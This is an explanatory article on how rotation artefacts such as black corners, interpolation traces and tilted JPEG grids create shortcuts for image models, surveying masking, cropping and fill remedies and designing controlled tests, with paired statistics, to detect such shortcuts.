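To test networks that outline objects in medical images, *Circle Representation for Medical Instance Object Segmentation* (2024) rotates each test image by 90°, rotates the network's outlines back and compares them with hand-drawn outlines. It avoids other angles because interpolation would change the brightness values.

In *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs without rotation, then tested them on photographs in all four orientations. An ordinary network classified 93.2% of upright photographs correctly but averaged only 52.7% over the four orientations. A network built to give the same answer after every quarter turn scored 93.4% on both. Quarter turns create no border and need no interpolation, so neither can explain these differences.

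Right-angle turns test only four orientations. A model designed to give the same answer at 0° and 90° may still give different answers at 10° or 45°. Right-angle turns are also a poor test for a model trained on rotations of up to 45° either way. If it fails on a dog lying on its side, the reason could simply be that its training never included such a picture, rather than that it used the corners.

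A quarter turn can also matter to a network because of the way the network samples the picture. Many layers look at the picture through a small window that moves several pixels at a time. Edixhoven and colleagues show that the window lands on the same pixels before and after a quarter turn only if

(i − k) mod s = 0,

where i is the width of the layer's input, k the width of the window and s the size of its steps. They trained a small network, supposedly unaffected by quarter turns, to tell a picture from its turned copy. With a picture 32 pixels wide it succeeded perfectly, and with one 33 pixels wide it couldn't do it at all. So a tester who wants the cleanest comparison has to check the input size too.

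### A circular mask on every picture

Blackening everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame gives rotated and upright pictures the same border, because a circle looks the same at every angle. The circle keeps π/4, or 78.5%, of a square picture. Boominathan and colleagues chose a circular region because the usual way of rotating a picture can change its dimensions by an amount that depends on the angle.

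Edixhoven and colleagues call their version CircleCrop. They wanted to measure the accuracy a network loses because of rotation, separately from the further loss caused by corner artefacts. They apply the mask in both training and testing, because otherwise black corners would appear only in the test. Their results don't show how much the mask helps on photographs, because they rotated photographs only by right angles and tested intermediate angles on MNIST, where the corners are already black.

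*H-NeXt* (Karella, Šroubek and colleagues, 2023) used masked photographs to test a network designed to give the same answer at every orientation. The network was trained only on upright CIFAR-10 pictures and tested at twelve angles, 30° apart. One version was right on 59.7% of upright pictures and on 56.3% at each of the intermediate angles the paper lists. Its average over all twelve angles was 57.4%, which matches a score of 59.7% at 90°, 180° and 270° as well. The most accurate version shows the same pattern, with 64.2% on upright pictures and 60.1% at intermediate angles.

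The mask was the same at every angle, so the remaining gap of three to four points can't come from the border. The gap appears at all the angles that need interpolation and apparently at none of those that don't. Blur from interpolation is therefore a likely cause, especially as the network trained only on sharp images. But the network's filters also lie on a square grid, which fits right-angle rotations better than others, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of blur.

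Karella and colleagues also put circular masks on the feature maps inside the network, because these maps are square and process a rotated picture differently at the corners. On MNIST, an older design scored about 13 percentage points lower on digits rotated by 45° than on upright ones. Finer sampling and larger filters reduced the gap to about 7 points, and adding the internal masks reduced it to about 1. The digits have no visible border, so this last gain must have come from masking the border inside the network.

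A mask can also help prove that no rotation within a given range will change a classifier's answer for a particular picture. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) puts a black circular mask on each picture before the classifier receives it, so the proof holds whatever fill is used. The proof still requires a limit on the errors from interpolation, which affect the pixels inside the circle. For rotations of up to 30° either way, the classifier was correct and the proof succeeded on 30.4% of ImageNet test pictures.

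Some details of the mask matter:

- The program should apply it last. If it masks the picture and then rotates it, interpolation blurs the edge of the circle in rotated pictures but not in upright ones.
- The largest possible circle touches the photograph's edges at four points, and these points move with the angle. Interpolation can blend the outermost pixels there with the fill, so it is safer to make the circle a pixel or two smaller.
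- Someone who uses the trained model has to mask new photographs as well, or the model will receive full corners that it never saw in training.

Woehrer mentions a variant by Follmann and Böttger that smooths the edge of the circle with a small blur. The blur doesn't change what the mask hides.

The mask works less well when the program also shrinks or shifts the picture. If the program shrinks the picture to 0.8 of its original width, the circle must shrink to 50% of the frame's area to hide the border. If the program can also shift the picture by a tenth of the frame both horizontally and vertically, the largest safe circle covers only about 21%.

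### Cropping a different amount at each angle

Instead of covering the corners, a program can cut out the largest upright square that lies wholly inside the rotated photograph. For a photograph with sides of length 1, that square has a side of

1/(sin θ + cos θ)

for angles between 0° and 90°. It keeps 75% of the area at 10°, 54% at 30° and 50% at 45°. No empty corner remains, and at small angles little of the scene is lost.

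But the size of the crop depends on the angle. In the photograph of 201 by 201 pixels, the crop is 174 pixels wide after a turn of 10° and 147 pixels wide after a turn of 30°. Most networks need inputs of a fixed size, so the program then enlarges the crop, by a factor of 1.16 at 10° and 1.37 at 30°. The dog looks larger at larger angles, which is a weak clue because dogs differ in size anyway. The enlargement also softens the picture and stretches any JPEG grid, putting its seams 9.3 pixels apart at 10° and 10.9 pixels apart at 30°. A network that could measure the seams could work out the angle from their spacing as well as their slope.

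The crop's size doesn't give the direction of the turn, since 10° to the left and 10° to the right need the same crop. For a square picture, 80° needs that crop too. Woehrer, who cuts the largest upright rectangle from photographs of any shape, notes that its dimensions are the same for θ, −θ, 180° − θ and 180° + θ. He concludes that the crop's shape alone can't supply an angle in the full range, as his task requires. This is less reassuring for a classifier trained on tilts of up to 45°, because the crop then gives the size of the tilt, though not its direction.

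Woehrer also measured how much a visible border helps by training two networks to predict the angle of rotated photographs, which were either cropped or left with black corners. Averaged over five training runs, one network's error fell from 1.24° with cropping to 0.86° with black corners, while the other's hardly changed (1.23° and 1.24°). Some of the first network's improvement may be chance, because its errors across the five runs with cropping had a standard deviation of 0.53°. All the photographs also carried the tilted JPEG grid, which gave the networks another way to find the angle whether or not the corners were visible.

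### One crop for every picture

Cropping every picture, including the upright ones, to the square that fits at the largest angle in use keeps the crop from depending on the angle. This keeps 86% of the width and 75% of the area for angles up to 10° either way, and 71% of the width and 50% of the area for angles up to 45° or beyond. A crop of this kind recovered most of the accuracy that H2RBox had lost to black corners.

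A fixed crop enlarges every picture by the same amount, so the network can't infer the angle from the enlargement. It discards more of the scene than the circular mask does (50% instead of 21.5%), but the network receives a full square with no black in it. Half a photograph may be enough when the subject is small and central, but if a dog fills the frame, the crop may cut off its ears and tail.

The loss of pixels matters little if the original photograph is large. Many networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The source has to be at least 317 pixels wide (224 times the square root of 2) to fill such a square at any angle, and most cameras produce pictures more than ten times as wide. But for a CIFAR-10 picture, the crop keeps only 22 of the 32 pixels in each row.

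A larger source image doesn't by itself restore the lost surroundings, because the crop still contains only the central half of the scene. The photographer also has to leave a margin around the subject. The remedy therefore suits new photographs taken for the purpose, or scenes large enough to cut many windows from, better than collections that are already tightly cropped.

Rotating a large photograph at full size and shrinking it afterwards should also weaken both the ripples and the JPEG seams, because each pixel of the small picture averages many pixels of the rotated one. Shrinking leaves its own traces, but they line up with the edges of the frame and are the same at every rotation angle.

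### Reflection, replication and other fills

All the remedies so far discard part of the scene. Changing the fill keeps everything that is still in the frame, but the program has to fill the same empty triangles, and any fill meets the photograph along the same slanting edge.

Reflection continues the picture's colours and textures across that edge, so there is usually no step in brightness, but it makes the edge a line of symmetry. *Finding the Reflection Point* (Choi and Greer, 2025) shows how easily a program can find such a line, using photographs of construction workers that someone had padded with mirrored strips along the sides. For each possible line, the program folds the strip outside over the strip just inside and calculates the average squared difference between them. It takes the line with the smallest difference as the start of the padding. If even that difference is above a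 threshold, it treats the side as unpadded.

On 400 labelled pictures, 99% of the lines the method reported were correct, and it found 94% of the actual lines, despite noise from compression and resizing. These figures are slightly optimistic, because Choi and Greer chose the threshold on the same pictures. Rotation tilts the lines of symmetry, so a program would also have to search over angles, but the method would otherwise be the same. A network could in principle learn a similar comparison.

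Mirroring also duplicates objects. When Choi and Greer removed the mirrored padding, the average precision of an existing detector rose from 0.47 to 0.61 for hard hats and from 0.68 to 0.73 for people. They attribute the lower scores with padding to distorted people and missing or inconsistent labels in the mirrored strips. They had not trained the detector on these pictures, so the lower scores came from an unfair test and not from a learned shortcut.

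Replication stretches each edge pixel into a streak at right angles to the edge, and the direction of the streaks shows the rotation angle. On an even background, the streaks are almost invisible. Stangl, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation*, therefore checked the background before using this fill, because they were testing a program that finds defects in manufactured objects and a strange-looking corner could be mistaken for a defect.

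For each kind of object, they turned the pictures by 45° and scored the filled corners by their average squared difference from the original ones. The scores ranged from 0.0003 for metal nuts to 0.93 for zips. They dropped the kinds that scored above a set limit, looked at the pictures of the rest and kept six of the fifteen kinds. Leather and wood failed this inspection, although they scored lower than capsules, which passed. Both have texture right across the picture, and smearing it produces something that looks like damage even when the score is low. The score is a useful first check for other collections, but it doesn't replace looking at the pictures.

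*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes another fill, for pictures in which a network had to find the centre line of a row of plants. The program laid the rotated picture over the original, which left parts of the original visible in the corners. These artefacts show the scene at its old angle, so a network could compare them with the rest of the picture. The project rotated pictures clockwise about the bottom left corner or anticlockwise about the bottom right one, because the bottom of the picture might contain features that the network needed. These rotations keep the bottom of the frame full and move the empty areas to the top and one side.

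Filling the border with a random colour for each picture prevents a network from relying on black, but the edge remains visible because an evenly coloured triangle stands out against a photograph. Random noise also leaves a visible edge, because its grain differs from that of the photograph. Inpainting, in which a generative model extends the scene plausibly, can make the edge invisible to people. But the generator would leave faint traces throughout the filled triangles, and the shape of those triangles would still reveal the rotation angle. Inpainting also takes far more computing time than the other fills and may add objects that were never there.

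### What happens to accuracy when the fill changes

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture affect classifiers. Their hardest test tries 775 combinations of angle and shift on each picture and counts the picture as correct only if the classifier is right every time. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 92.6% on untouched pictures to 2.8% on this test.

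Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this drop occurred because parts of the object had left the frame. They put each picture on a larger black canvas before transforming it, so that nothing was lost, and trained new networks on these pictures. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it was lower than before (15.4% instead of 31.4%). Lost content therefore doesn't explain the failures. But the black canvas doesn't hide the border, because it shows the whole outline of the rotated photograph.

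They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on randomly rotated and shifted pictures with different fills and tested each network with both fills. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Fill in training | Untouched pictures | Random changes, black fill | Random changes, mirrored fill | Worst case, black fill | Worst case, mirrored fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90.3 | 91.1 | 87.7 | 59.9 | 40.6 |
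| Mirrored | 92.3 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 41.5 | 54.0 |
| Black or mirrored, at random | 91.8 | 91.0 | 91.3 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

Changing the fill between training and testing lowered scores by about 3 points on random changes and by 12 to 19 points in the worst case, so the networks had clearly adapted to the fill they were trained with. They adapted to mirroring as well as to black, so mirroring is not a neutral fill. Alternating between the two during training removed most of the loss by teaching the network to handle both kinds of corner. However, the slanting edge is in the same place with either fill, and a network can still use it to work out the angle.

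The pictures in the untouched column contain no fill. The network trained with black fill did slightly worse on them than on pictures that had been rotated and shifted, even though the untouched ones were upright and complete. The network trained with mirrored fill did better on the untouched pictures. Interpolation softened the training pictures equally in both cases, so softness doesn't explain the difference. The black-fill result could mean that the network relied on the black borders, or only that it had adapted to pictures that have them.

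Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, built a system much like the imagined classifier described earlier, which turns the picture back. One network estimates the rotation and shift, the program uses the estimate to correct the picture, and a second network classifies the result. They suspected that black borders would give the first network an unfair advantage, so they also trained it on pictures with borders filled by reflection.

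With black borders, the system reached a worst-case accuracy of 83.1% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers; with reflection, it reached 84.3% and 90.3%. The type of fill therefore made little difference. The first network may have relied mostly on the scene, or it may have used the mirror line as effectively as the black edge. Only a test without any border could distinguish these explanations.

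These high scores also depend on having the original picture and knowing the true change, neither of which is available in real use. The program subtracted the estimated change from the true one and applied the small remainder to the original picture. When it corrected the already rotated picture instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 44.9% with black borders and 42.8% with reflection. Both are below the 58.3% that a single network reached after ordinary training on rotated and shifted pictures. Rotating a picture back doesn't restore what left the frame, and it adds new empty areas and a second round of interpolation.

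### Which remedy removes which artefact

A mask or a fixed crop removes the information in the border, but none of the fills do. Neither removes the traces inside the picture. To deal with those traces, Woehrer re-saves every picture as a JPEG after rotating it. The table assumes square pictures rotated about their centre.

| Remedy | Border | Interpolation traces | Tilted JPEG grid | Main cost |
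|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle turns only | Never arises | Never arise | Never arises, though the blocks may start at a different pixel | Covers only four orientations |
| Same circular mask on every picture | Hidden | Remain | Remains | 21.5% of the picture, and more if the program also shrinks or shifts it |
| Largest upright square at each angle | Removed, but the size of the crop gives the size of the tilt | Remain, with extra softness that depends on the angle | Remains, and its spacing also depends on the angle | Up to 50% of the picture |
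| One fixed crop for every picture | Removed | Remain | Remains | 50% of the picture if all angles are allowed |
| Fixed crop from a large source, shrunk afterwards | Removed | Weaker | Weaker | Large originals with a margin around the subject |
| Reflection | Becomes a line of symmetry | Remain | Remains | Duplicated and distorted objects |
| Replication | Becomes streaks, invisible on an even background | Remain | Remains | Smeared texture |
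| Random colour or noise | Still visible, in an unpredictable colour or pattern | Remain | Remains | Unnatural corners |
| Inpainting | Hard for people to see, but generated areas carry their own traces | Remain | Remains in the original part | Computing time and invented content |

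## How can a test on artefact-free images tell a shortcut from genuine invariance?

A circular mask or a fixed crop hides the border of a rotated picture but leaves the traces of rotation inside it. A photograph of a tilted object has neither the border nor the traces if no program has rotated it. If a model trained on rotated files does as well on such photographs as on rotated files, it doesn't depend on the artefacts. If it does worse, the missing artefacts are one possible reason, and control models and matched pictures are needed to separate it from the others.

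### Photographs of printed pictures

Tuggener and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on a system they call artificial mental rotation. It works much like the imagined classifier that turns the picture back, combining a module that estimates the angle with an ordinary classifier trained only on upright pictures. The module learns from pictures that software has rotated by known angles. A circular mask hides their corners, but the researchers were concerned that the software might leave invisible traces that revealed the angle.

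They therefore printed seven ImageNet pictures of different classes on an office printer, with guide lines for setting the angle. They turned each print in steps of 30° and photographed it by hand at all twelve angles. The classifier alone classified 48 of the 84 photographs correctly (57%). With the module, it classified 81 correctly (96%).

The paper shows two of the seven pictures in detail. Without the module, the classifier recognised the bell only when it was upright, but it recognised the dog at every angle except those from 150° to 240°. The module correctly turned all but one of the photographs of these two pictures.

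These photographs contain no traces of rotation software, so a module that could detect only such traces could not have raised the score from 57% to 96%. The test is good evidence that the module can find the angle from what the picture shows. In 2023, Tuggener and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that it relied on the content and not on artefacts. By 2025 they acknowledged that it might also have learned some artefacts, although these had not stopped it from learning features that work on real photographs.

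The later wording fits the evidence better. A classifier can usually recognise a dog that is still tilted by 10° or 20°, so naming the object correctly requires only a rough angle. A module could therefore pass the test while taking the rough angle from the scene and the last few degrees from a trace, as some of Woehrer's networks did. The paper also gives no score for the same seven pictures rotated by software. The system was right on 75.5% of rotated ImageNet pictures overall, so these seven were evidently easy, and a loss of a few points on the real photographs would have gone unnoticed.

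Seven pictures are also a small sample, and photographing each print twelve times doesn't make it much larger. If the module fails on a share f of all pictures, the chance that it succeeds on seven picked at random is (1 − f)⁷, which is still 5% when f is 35%. Even a perfect result would thus be compatible with failure on about a third of all pictures.

Prints can also carry traces that turn with the paper. ImageNet pictures are JPEG files, so a printer reproduces any visible block seams. The printer's dots also form a regular pattern. Printing and photographing probably blur the seams too much for a network to use, but a tester can reduce the doubt by shrinking a large photograph before printing it.

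The test also leaves out the models most relevant here, ordinary classifiers trained on rotated pictures. Tuggener and colleagues had trained such classifiers, but they report only the upright-trained classifier's results on the printed pictures, with and without the module. The 84 photographs are public, so anyone could run the rotation-trained classifiers on them.

### Tilted cameras

Tilting the camera is simpler. The scene then fills the corners, while the sensor's colour mosaic and the JPEG grid stay parallel to the frame. If the camera turns about the axis of its lens, the largest circle that fits in the frame shows the same part of the scene at every angle, and only the area outside it takes in different parts. A tripod and a spirit level can set the angle to within about a degree.

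A zoom lens does the same for size. Zooming out from a fixed position makes the object smaller and fills the rest of the frame with its real surroundings. Walking away also makes the object smaller, but it changes the perspective too.

Some existing collections contain photographs taken with a turned camera. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) tested five models that estimate camera positions and the shape of a scene from a set of photographs. One standard benchmark, ETH3D, includes 34 photographs stored sideways. They compared the models' results on sets containing these photographs before and after turning the sideways photographs upright. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sideways photographs lowered the accuracy of the estimated camera positions by 0.04 to 0.29, depending on the model.

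They also did the reverse in 30 other scenes, taking twelve upright photographs and turning three of them sideways by software. This lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.36. The models did worse with the sideways versions in both comparisons, even though the software had turned the upright versions in the first and the sideways ones in the second, so traces of the digital turn can't be the main cause of the drop.

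Both comparisons used quarter turns, which leave few traces, but even a quarter turn on a computer differs slightly from a quarter turn of the camera. *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?* (2024) describes a network trained to identify which camera model took a picture. It lost accuracy when a program turned the test pictures by 90°, because it had learned to use directional traces in camera images. Software turns these traces along with the scene, whereas turning the camera leaves them in their usual direction. After training that included random quarter turns, the network was right on 93.2% of ordinary pictures, slightly fewer than before, and also coped with turned ones. Such traces are much less useful to a network that names animals.

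Tests that use a turned camera have to account for the orientation tag, a note in the image file that tells software which way up to show the picture. If the model's loading program applies the tag, a photograph taken with the camera on its side reaches the model upright, so the test doesn't measure how the model handles rotation. Shi and Gong found that the official loading program applied the tag for one of the five models and ignored it for the other four.

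### Rendered scenes and composites

Computer graphics gives the tester more control, because a program that draws a three-dimensional scene can roll its virtual camera by exactly 30° and leave everything else unchanged. The program computes every pixel from the scene instead of rotating a finished picture, and it can produce thousands of pairs. However, the surfaces in the scene often come from photographs, which the program has to interpolate. Rendered pictures also look different from photographs, which may lower a model's score at every angle.

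Such a test should change only the camera's roll, because turning an object in depth shows another side of it, which is a harder problem. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (Dinh and Deny, 2026) cites several studies in which strong networks had trouble with objects in unusual poses, sizes or positions.

An easier alternative is to make a composite, where a program cuts an object out of its photograph, transforms only the object and pastes it onto an unaltered background. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, built a family of datasets called Transforms-2D this way. They used 61 cut-out objects, such as food, vehicles and animals, and 867 nature photographs as backgrounds. The program can rotate an object by any angle or shrink it to as little as 40% of its size, and the finished pictures are 32 by 32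 pixels. The background always fills the frame, so neither operation leaves a border.

Speicher and colleagues used pairs of these pictures to measure invariance. Both pictures in a pair have the same object and background and differ only in the transformation. If g(x) is the list of features a network computes for a picture x, the measure is

sensitivity = average of ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ over such pairs ÷ average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ over random pairs.

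A sensitivity of 0 means that the transformation doesn't change the features, and 1 means that it changes them as much as swapping the picture for a random one. Speicher and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 18 transformations, including changes of colour and blurring. On composites of objects that the networks had not trained on, the average sensitivity was 0.15 for the transformation a network had learned, compared with 0.42 for networks trained without transformations.

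On CIFAR-10 photographs the corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.44, so the advantage was much smaller. The program transformed the whole photograph, so rotation and shrinking could leave borders that were absent from the training images. These borders may explain part of the change. But the photographs also differ from the composites in other ways, and most of the 18 transformations leave no border.

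Dinh and Deny made simpler composites by cutting out MNIST digits, colouring them blue, rotating them in steps of 36° and placing them on random black-and-white checkerboards. Each digit kept the same checkerboard at every angle. An ordinary small network trained on angles from −72° to 72° did well in that range and much worse outside it. Rotation left no border at any angle, so unfamiliar corners can't explain the drop.

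Composites still contain resampling traces. Rotating the object interpolates its pixels, which makes it softer than the background and may add ripples. Any JPEG seams in the object rotate with it. A composite can therefore rule out the border as the cause of a result, but not these traces.

The program can reduce the traces by rotating the object at high resolution and then shrinking the finished composite. It can also resample the upright objects, for instance by rotating them by some angle and back, so that softness no longer distinguishes them from the tilted ones. In a composite, only the object is tilted, as when a chair has toppled, whereas a tilted camera tilts the floor as well. A model may handle one case better than the other.

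### Why a lower score proves little

Suppose a model does worse on photographs from a tilted camera than on images rotated by a program. The photographs lack the artefact, but the camera, the light and the individual objects may also differ. The framing differs too, because the corners show more of the scene, which can raise or lower the model's accuracy.

Shi and Gong's results show how much framing can matter. In their main tests, they gave each model every photograph whole, on a white square, so that turning a photograph changed nothing else. The sideways photographs in ETH3D lowered the accuracy of one model, π³, by 0.09. Shi and Gong then repeated the comparison with the model's official loading program, which stretches every photograph to the shape of the first. This time π³ scored 0.81 with the sideways photographs and 0.56 after they were turned upright. The stretching did more harm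 than the rotation, and a tester who didn't know about it would have concluded that π³ works better on sideways photographs.

### Comparing two models on two tests

A control model trained on the same scenes at the same angles, but without the artefact, shows how much of a drop in performance is unrelated to the shortcut. The tester evaluates both models on images with and without the artefact.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the model trained with black corners is right on 90% of tilted pictures that have black corners and on 70% of those that don't. The control model is right on 80% and 78%. The first model loses 20 points without the corners and the control loses 2. The difference of differences is

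(90 − 70) − (80 − 78) = 18 points.

The subtraction cancels out whatever makes the clean pictures harder for both models, such as poorer light. The 18 points come from something the first model learned because its training pictures had black corners.

That something need not be a shortcut, because the control was never trained on images with black corners, and their unfamiliarity alone may lower its score. Suppose they lower it by 6 points. A control familiar with them would have scored 86% and 78%, and the difference of differences would have been 20 − 8 = 12 points instead of 18. Tilted scenes with full corners are likewise unfamiliar to the first model and may lower its score of 70%. Both effects inflate the difference of differences.

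Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, report figures that show how large the first effect can be. They trained models on chest X-rays and on photographs of skin lesions, with and without an artificial shortcut, and tested them with and without it. The shortcut was either faint noise over the whole picture or a small square. It appeared in only one class during training, but equally often in both classes in the test that included it. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive picture above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing).

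The models trained on clean pictures could not have learned the shortcut, but noise in the test pictures still lowered their AUC from 0.754 to 0.709 on the X-rays and from 0.811 to 0.749 on the skin photographs. Squares changed it by at most 0.003. How much an unfamiliar artefact affects AUC therefore depends on the artefact, and a tester has to measure it.

Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise hid useful texture. If so, training on noisy images would not have removed the whole drop in performance. A model trained with equal noise in both classes would have helped to test this, because it would have been trained on noisy images but could not have used the noise to predict the class.

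### A third model with uninformative borders

The same idea works for rotation. A third model trains on tilted scenes with black corners that belong to a randomly chosen angle, so the corners carry no information about the tilt. Neither its training set nor the first model's contains tilted scenes with full corners, so the clean test is equally new to both models.

One can make all three training sets from the same large photographs:

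1. The program turns each photograph by a random angle θ and cuts out a central square small enough to be full at every angle.
2. For the first model, it paints black triangles over the corners, exactly where a turn by θ would have left them.
3. For the control, it leaves the corners as they are.
4. For the third model, it paints the triangles that belong to another angle, φ, which it draws from the same range without regard to θ.

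The three sets have the same scenes, tilts and interpolation, and differ only in the corner triangles. The first and third sets also hide the same area on average. All three still contain any tilted JPEG grid, and a model could infer the angle from it without using the corners. Saving every picture as a JPEG at the end hides most of that grid.

For shrinking, the program makes the scene smaller, with real surroundings, and then paints an empty frame onto the image. The frame's width matches the scale factor for the first model and a randomly chosen factor for the third.

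The table continues the illustration, again with invented numbers. In the test with black corners, the corners always match the tilt.

| Training pictures | Test with black corners | Test without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners that match the tilt | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Corners from a random angle | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| No black corners | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

The first model loses 11 points more than the third. Both were trained on images with black corners and neither on images with full ones, so the best explanation for the 11 points is that the first model used the information in the corners. The other 7 of the original 18 points come from unfamiliarity with full corners.

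No study described so far has used all three models to test a classifier trained with rotation augmentation. Woehrer made the closest measurement, on networks that estimate the rotation angle. Adding a tilted JPEG grid to the test pictures raised the share of answers within 2° of the true angle by 23 and 29 percentage points for two networks trained with such grids. For networks trained without them, the share changed by between −1.3 and +0.6 points.

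### Matched pairs

The two test sets should be as alike as the training sets, and it is best to make them in pairs. Both pictures in a pair show the same content at the same angle, with the same share of each hidden.

A photograph from a camera tilted by 30° can supply both the version with black triangles and the version without them. For the first, a program paints on the triangles that a digital rotation of 30° would have left, which hide 15.5% of the picture. Neither version has been digitally rotated, so interpolation can't explain a difference between them. But if the second version is the untouched photograph, it shows more of the scene, which may help the model and make its dependence on the triangles look smaller than it is.

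The second version should therefore also lose 15.5% of its area, but without revealing the tilt. In a picture of 201 by 201 pixels, the program can do this by blackening everything more than 105.6 pixels from the centre. The circle is slightly wider than the frame, so this removes only the four corners and leaves a border that would look the same at any tilt. The border's curved edge is unfamiliar to all three models, which is another reason to compare them with each other. The triangles from a −30° turn would hide the same area with straight edges, but they would indicate the wrong angle, which would make this a cue-conflict test.

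Pairs also make the statistics more precise. Suppose we test a model on 1,000 pairs. It gets both versions right in 710 pairs and both wrong in 110. In 140 pairs it is right only with the artefact, and in 40 only without it. Its accuracy is 85% with the artefact and 75% without, a difference of 10 percentage points.

McNemar's test asks whether chance could produce such a difference. It ignores the 820 pairs in which the two answers were both right or both wrong. If the artefact made no difference, each of the other 180 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. We would then expect about 90 in each direction, with a standard deviation of half the square root of 180, or 6.7. The observed 140 is about 7.5 standard deviations above 90. The usual form of the statistic is the square of this distance,

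(140 − 40)² / (140 + 40) = 55.6.

If the artefact made no difference, the value would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty and would almost never reach 55.6.

The size of the difference matters more than the test. Its standard error is

√(140 + 40 − (140 − 40)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 1.3 points,

so the 95% interval runs from about 7.4 to 12.6 points. With the same accuracies on two unrelated sets of 1,000 pictures, the interval would run from 6.5 to 13.5.

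McNemar's test covers only one model, so it can't show that a difference comes from a shortcut. Suppose the third model is right only with the artefact in 70 of the same pairs and only without it in 50, a difference of 2 points. The difference of differences is then 8 points, with a 95% interval from about 4.7 to 11.3 if we treat the two models' results as independent. Because both models saw the same pairs, it is better to subtract their results pair by pair and compute the interval from those 1,000 values.

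These formulas also assume that the pairs are independent, which twelve photographs of one printed bell are not. A tester with several photographs of each object should average over them first and treat each object as one observation.

### Repeating the training

Even an exact comparison of two trained networks can't show for certain which training method is better, because a second run of the same method gives a different network. In Woehrer's study, three runs of one configuration had average errors of 3.52°, 3.87° and 4.24°. This spread of 0.72° was larger than the gap between the best and second-best ways of training a classification model for each of the three network designs, so a single run of each method could easily have put the two in the wrong order.

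The tester should therefore train all three models several times, using the same starting weights and picture order for all three in each round. Each round yields one difference of differences. For example, if five rounds gave 9, 14, 11, 8 and 13 points, the average would be 11, with a 95% interval from about 7.8 to 14.2. This interval accounts for the variation between training runs, which the tester cannot measure by adding more test pictures.

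### What the possible results mean

The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results on tilted test pictures. "Loss" means the drop in accuracy when the matching black corners are missing.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The model with matching corners loses much more than the other two | It uses the corners to find the tilt, which is a shortcut |
| The models with matching and random corners lose equally, and the control loses little | Both are used to black corners and miss them, but there is no sign that either reads the angle |
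| All three lose equally | The clean pictures are harder for some other reason, such as framing or light |
| Only the control does worse with black corners than without | Black corners are unfamiliar to it |
| None loses anything, and all do well at every tilt | No sign of a shortcut, and good evidence of invariance |
| None loses anything, and all do badly on tilted pictures | The models have not learned to handle tilt, so there was little for a shortcut to improve |

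The last two rows differ only in the scores themselves. A model that ignores the corners is not necessarily invariant to rotation. To show invariance, the tester has to photograph the same objects with the camera level and tilted, and check that the model's predictions stay the same.

Results at different angles help confirm the first row. On clean photographs, a classifier that uses the corners to estimate the angle and undo the rotation should do well when the camera is level and worse as the tilt grows. Poor light would lower its score at every angle, including 0°. Unfamiliar combinations of tilt and full corners could also lower its score more at larger angles, but they should affect the third model in the same way.

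### When the test finds nothing

An artefact can be present in the data without a model using it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) describes a possible example in a dataset of multiple-choice questions, each made by removing a passage from a real document. The right answer is the original passage, usually written by a person, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model trained on these questions might learn to pick the passage that seems human-written.

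Xin first checked whether the artefact was detectable. A simple program using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.562, slightly better than guessing. Xin then trained one small language model on the original questions and a control model on the same number of questions with all the answers reworded by another model. Both trained models answered reworded questions, and then the same questions with one wrong answer restored to its original wording.

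Restoring the original wording lowered the first model's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. It lowered the control's accuracy by 2.7 points, although the control's training data did not contain the artefact. The loss must have had another cause, so the result is no evidence that the first model had learned to use the artefact. Without the control, the first model's loss would have looked like a small shortcut.

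However, this result is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. Xin trained each model once, for only 60 steps, and says that longer training might give a different result. The first model answered 28.3% of the original questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%, so it had learned very little. With 900 questions in the test, the difference between the two losses is uncertain by about 5 points either way if we treat the scores as independent. The test is also flawed because a language model wrote the restored answer, so a model that had learned to prefer human writing would have no obvious reason to choose it.

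Before the test, the tester should decide how large a difference would matter, for example 2 points. A difference of 0.5 points with an interval from −2.8 to 3.8 is "not significant", but it doesn't rule out a difference of 2 points. To rule that out with the same estimate, the interval would have to extend less than 1.5 points either way, which would take about five times as many pairs.

It is also worth checking that the test can detect a shortcut. The tester can do this by building the imagined classifier that reads the corners and turns the picture back, since it depends on the corners by design. If this classifier passes the test on clean photographs, the test can't detect the shortcut, and a good result for any other model is no evidence that the model avoids it.

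## How can one find out which trace a model reads?

Rotation leaves several artefacts at once. A test on clean photographs can show that a model depends on artefacts, but not which ones. The best worked example of identifying them is Woehrer's 2026 study of networks that estimate a photograph's tilt over the full circle. He cropped away the black corners so that the networks would have to learn from the scene, but many learned to use another trace.

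### One more JPEG save

The first version of the study reported a mean error of 2.84° for a model trained on about 117,000 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO 2017. Half of its errors were below 0.55°. Woehrer's public description of the model still gave these figures in April 2026, and they gave no sign of a shortcut. The study did control for the border by comparing cropped pictures with pictures that had black corners, as described earlier. But both kinds carried the tilted JPEG grid, so the comparison could not show whether the model used it.

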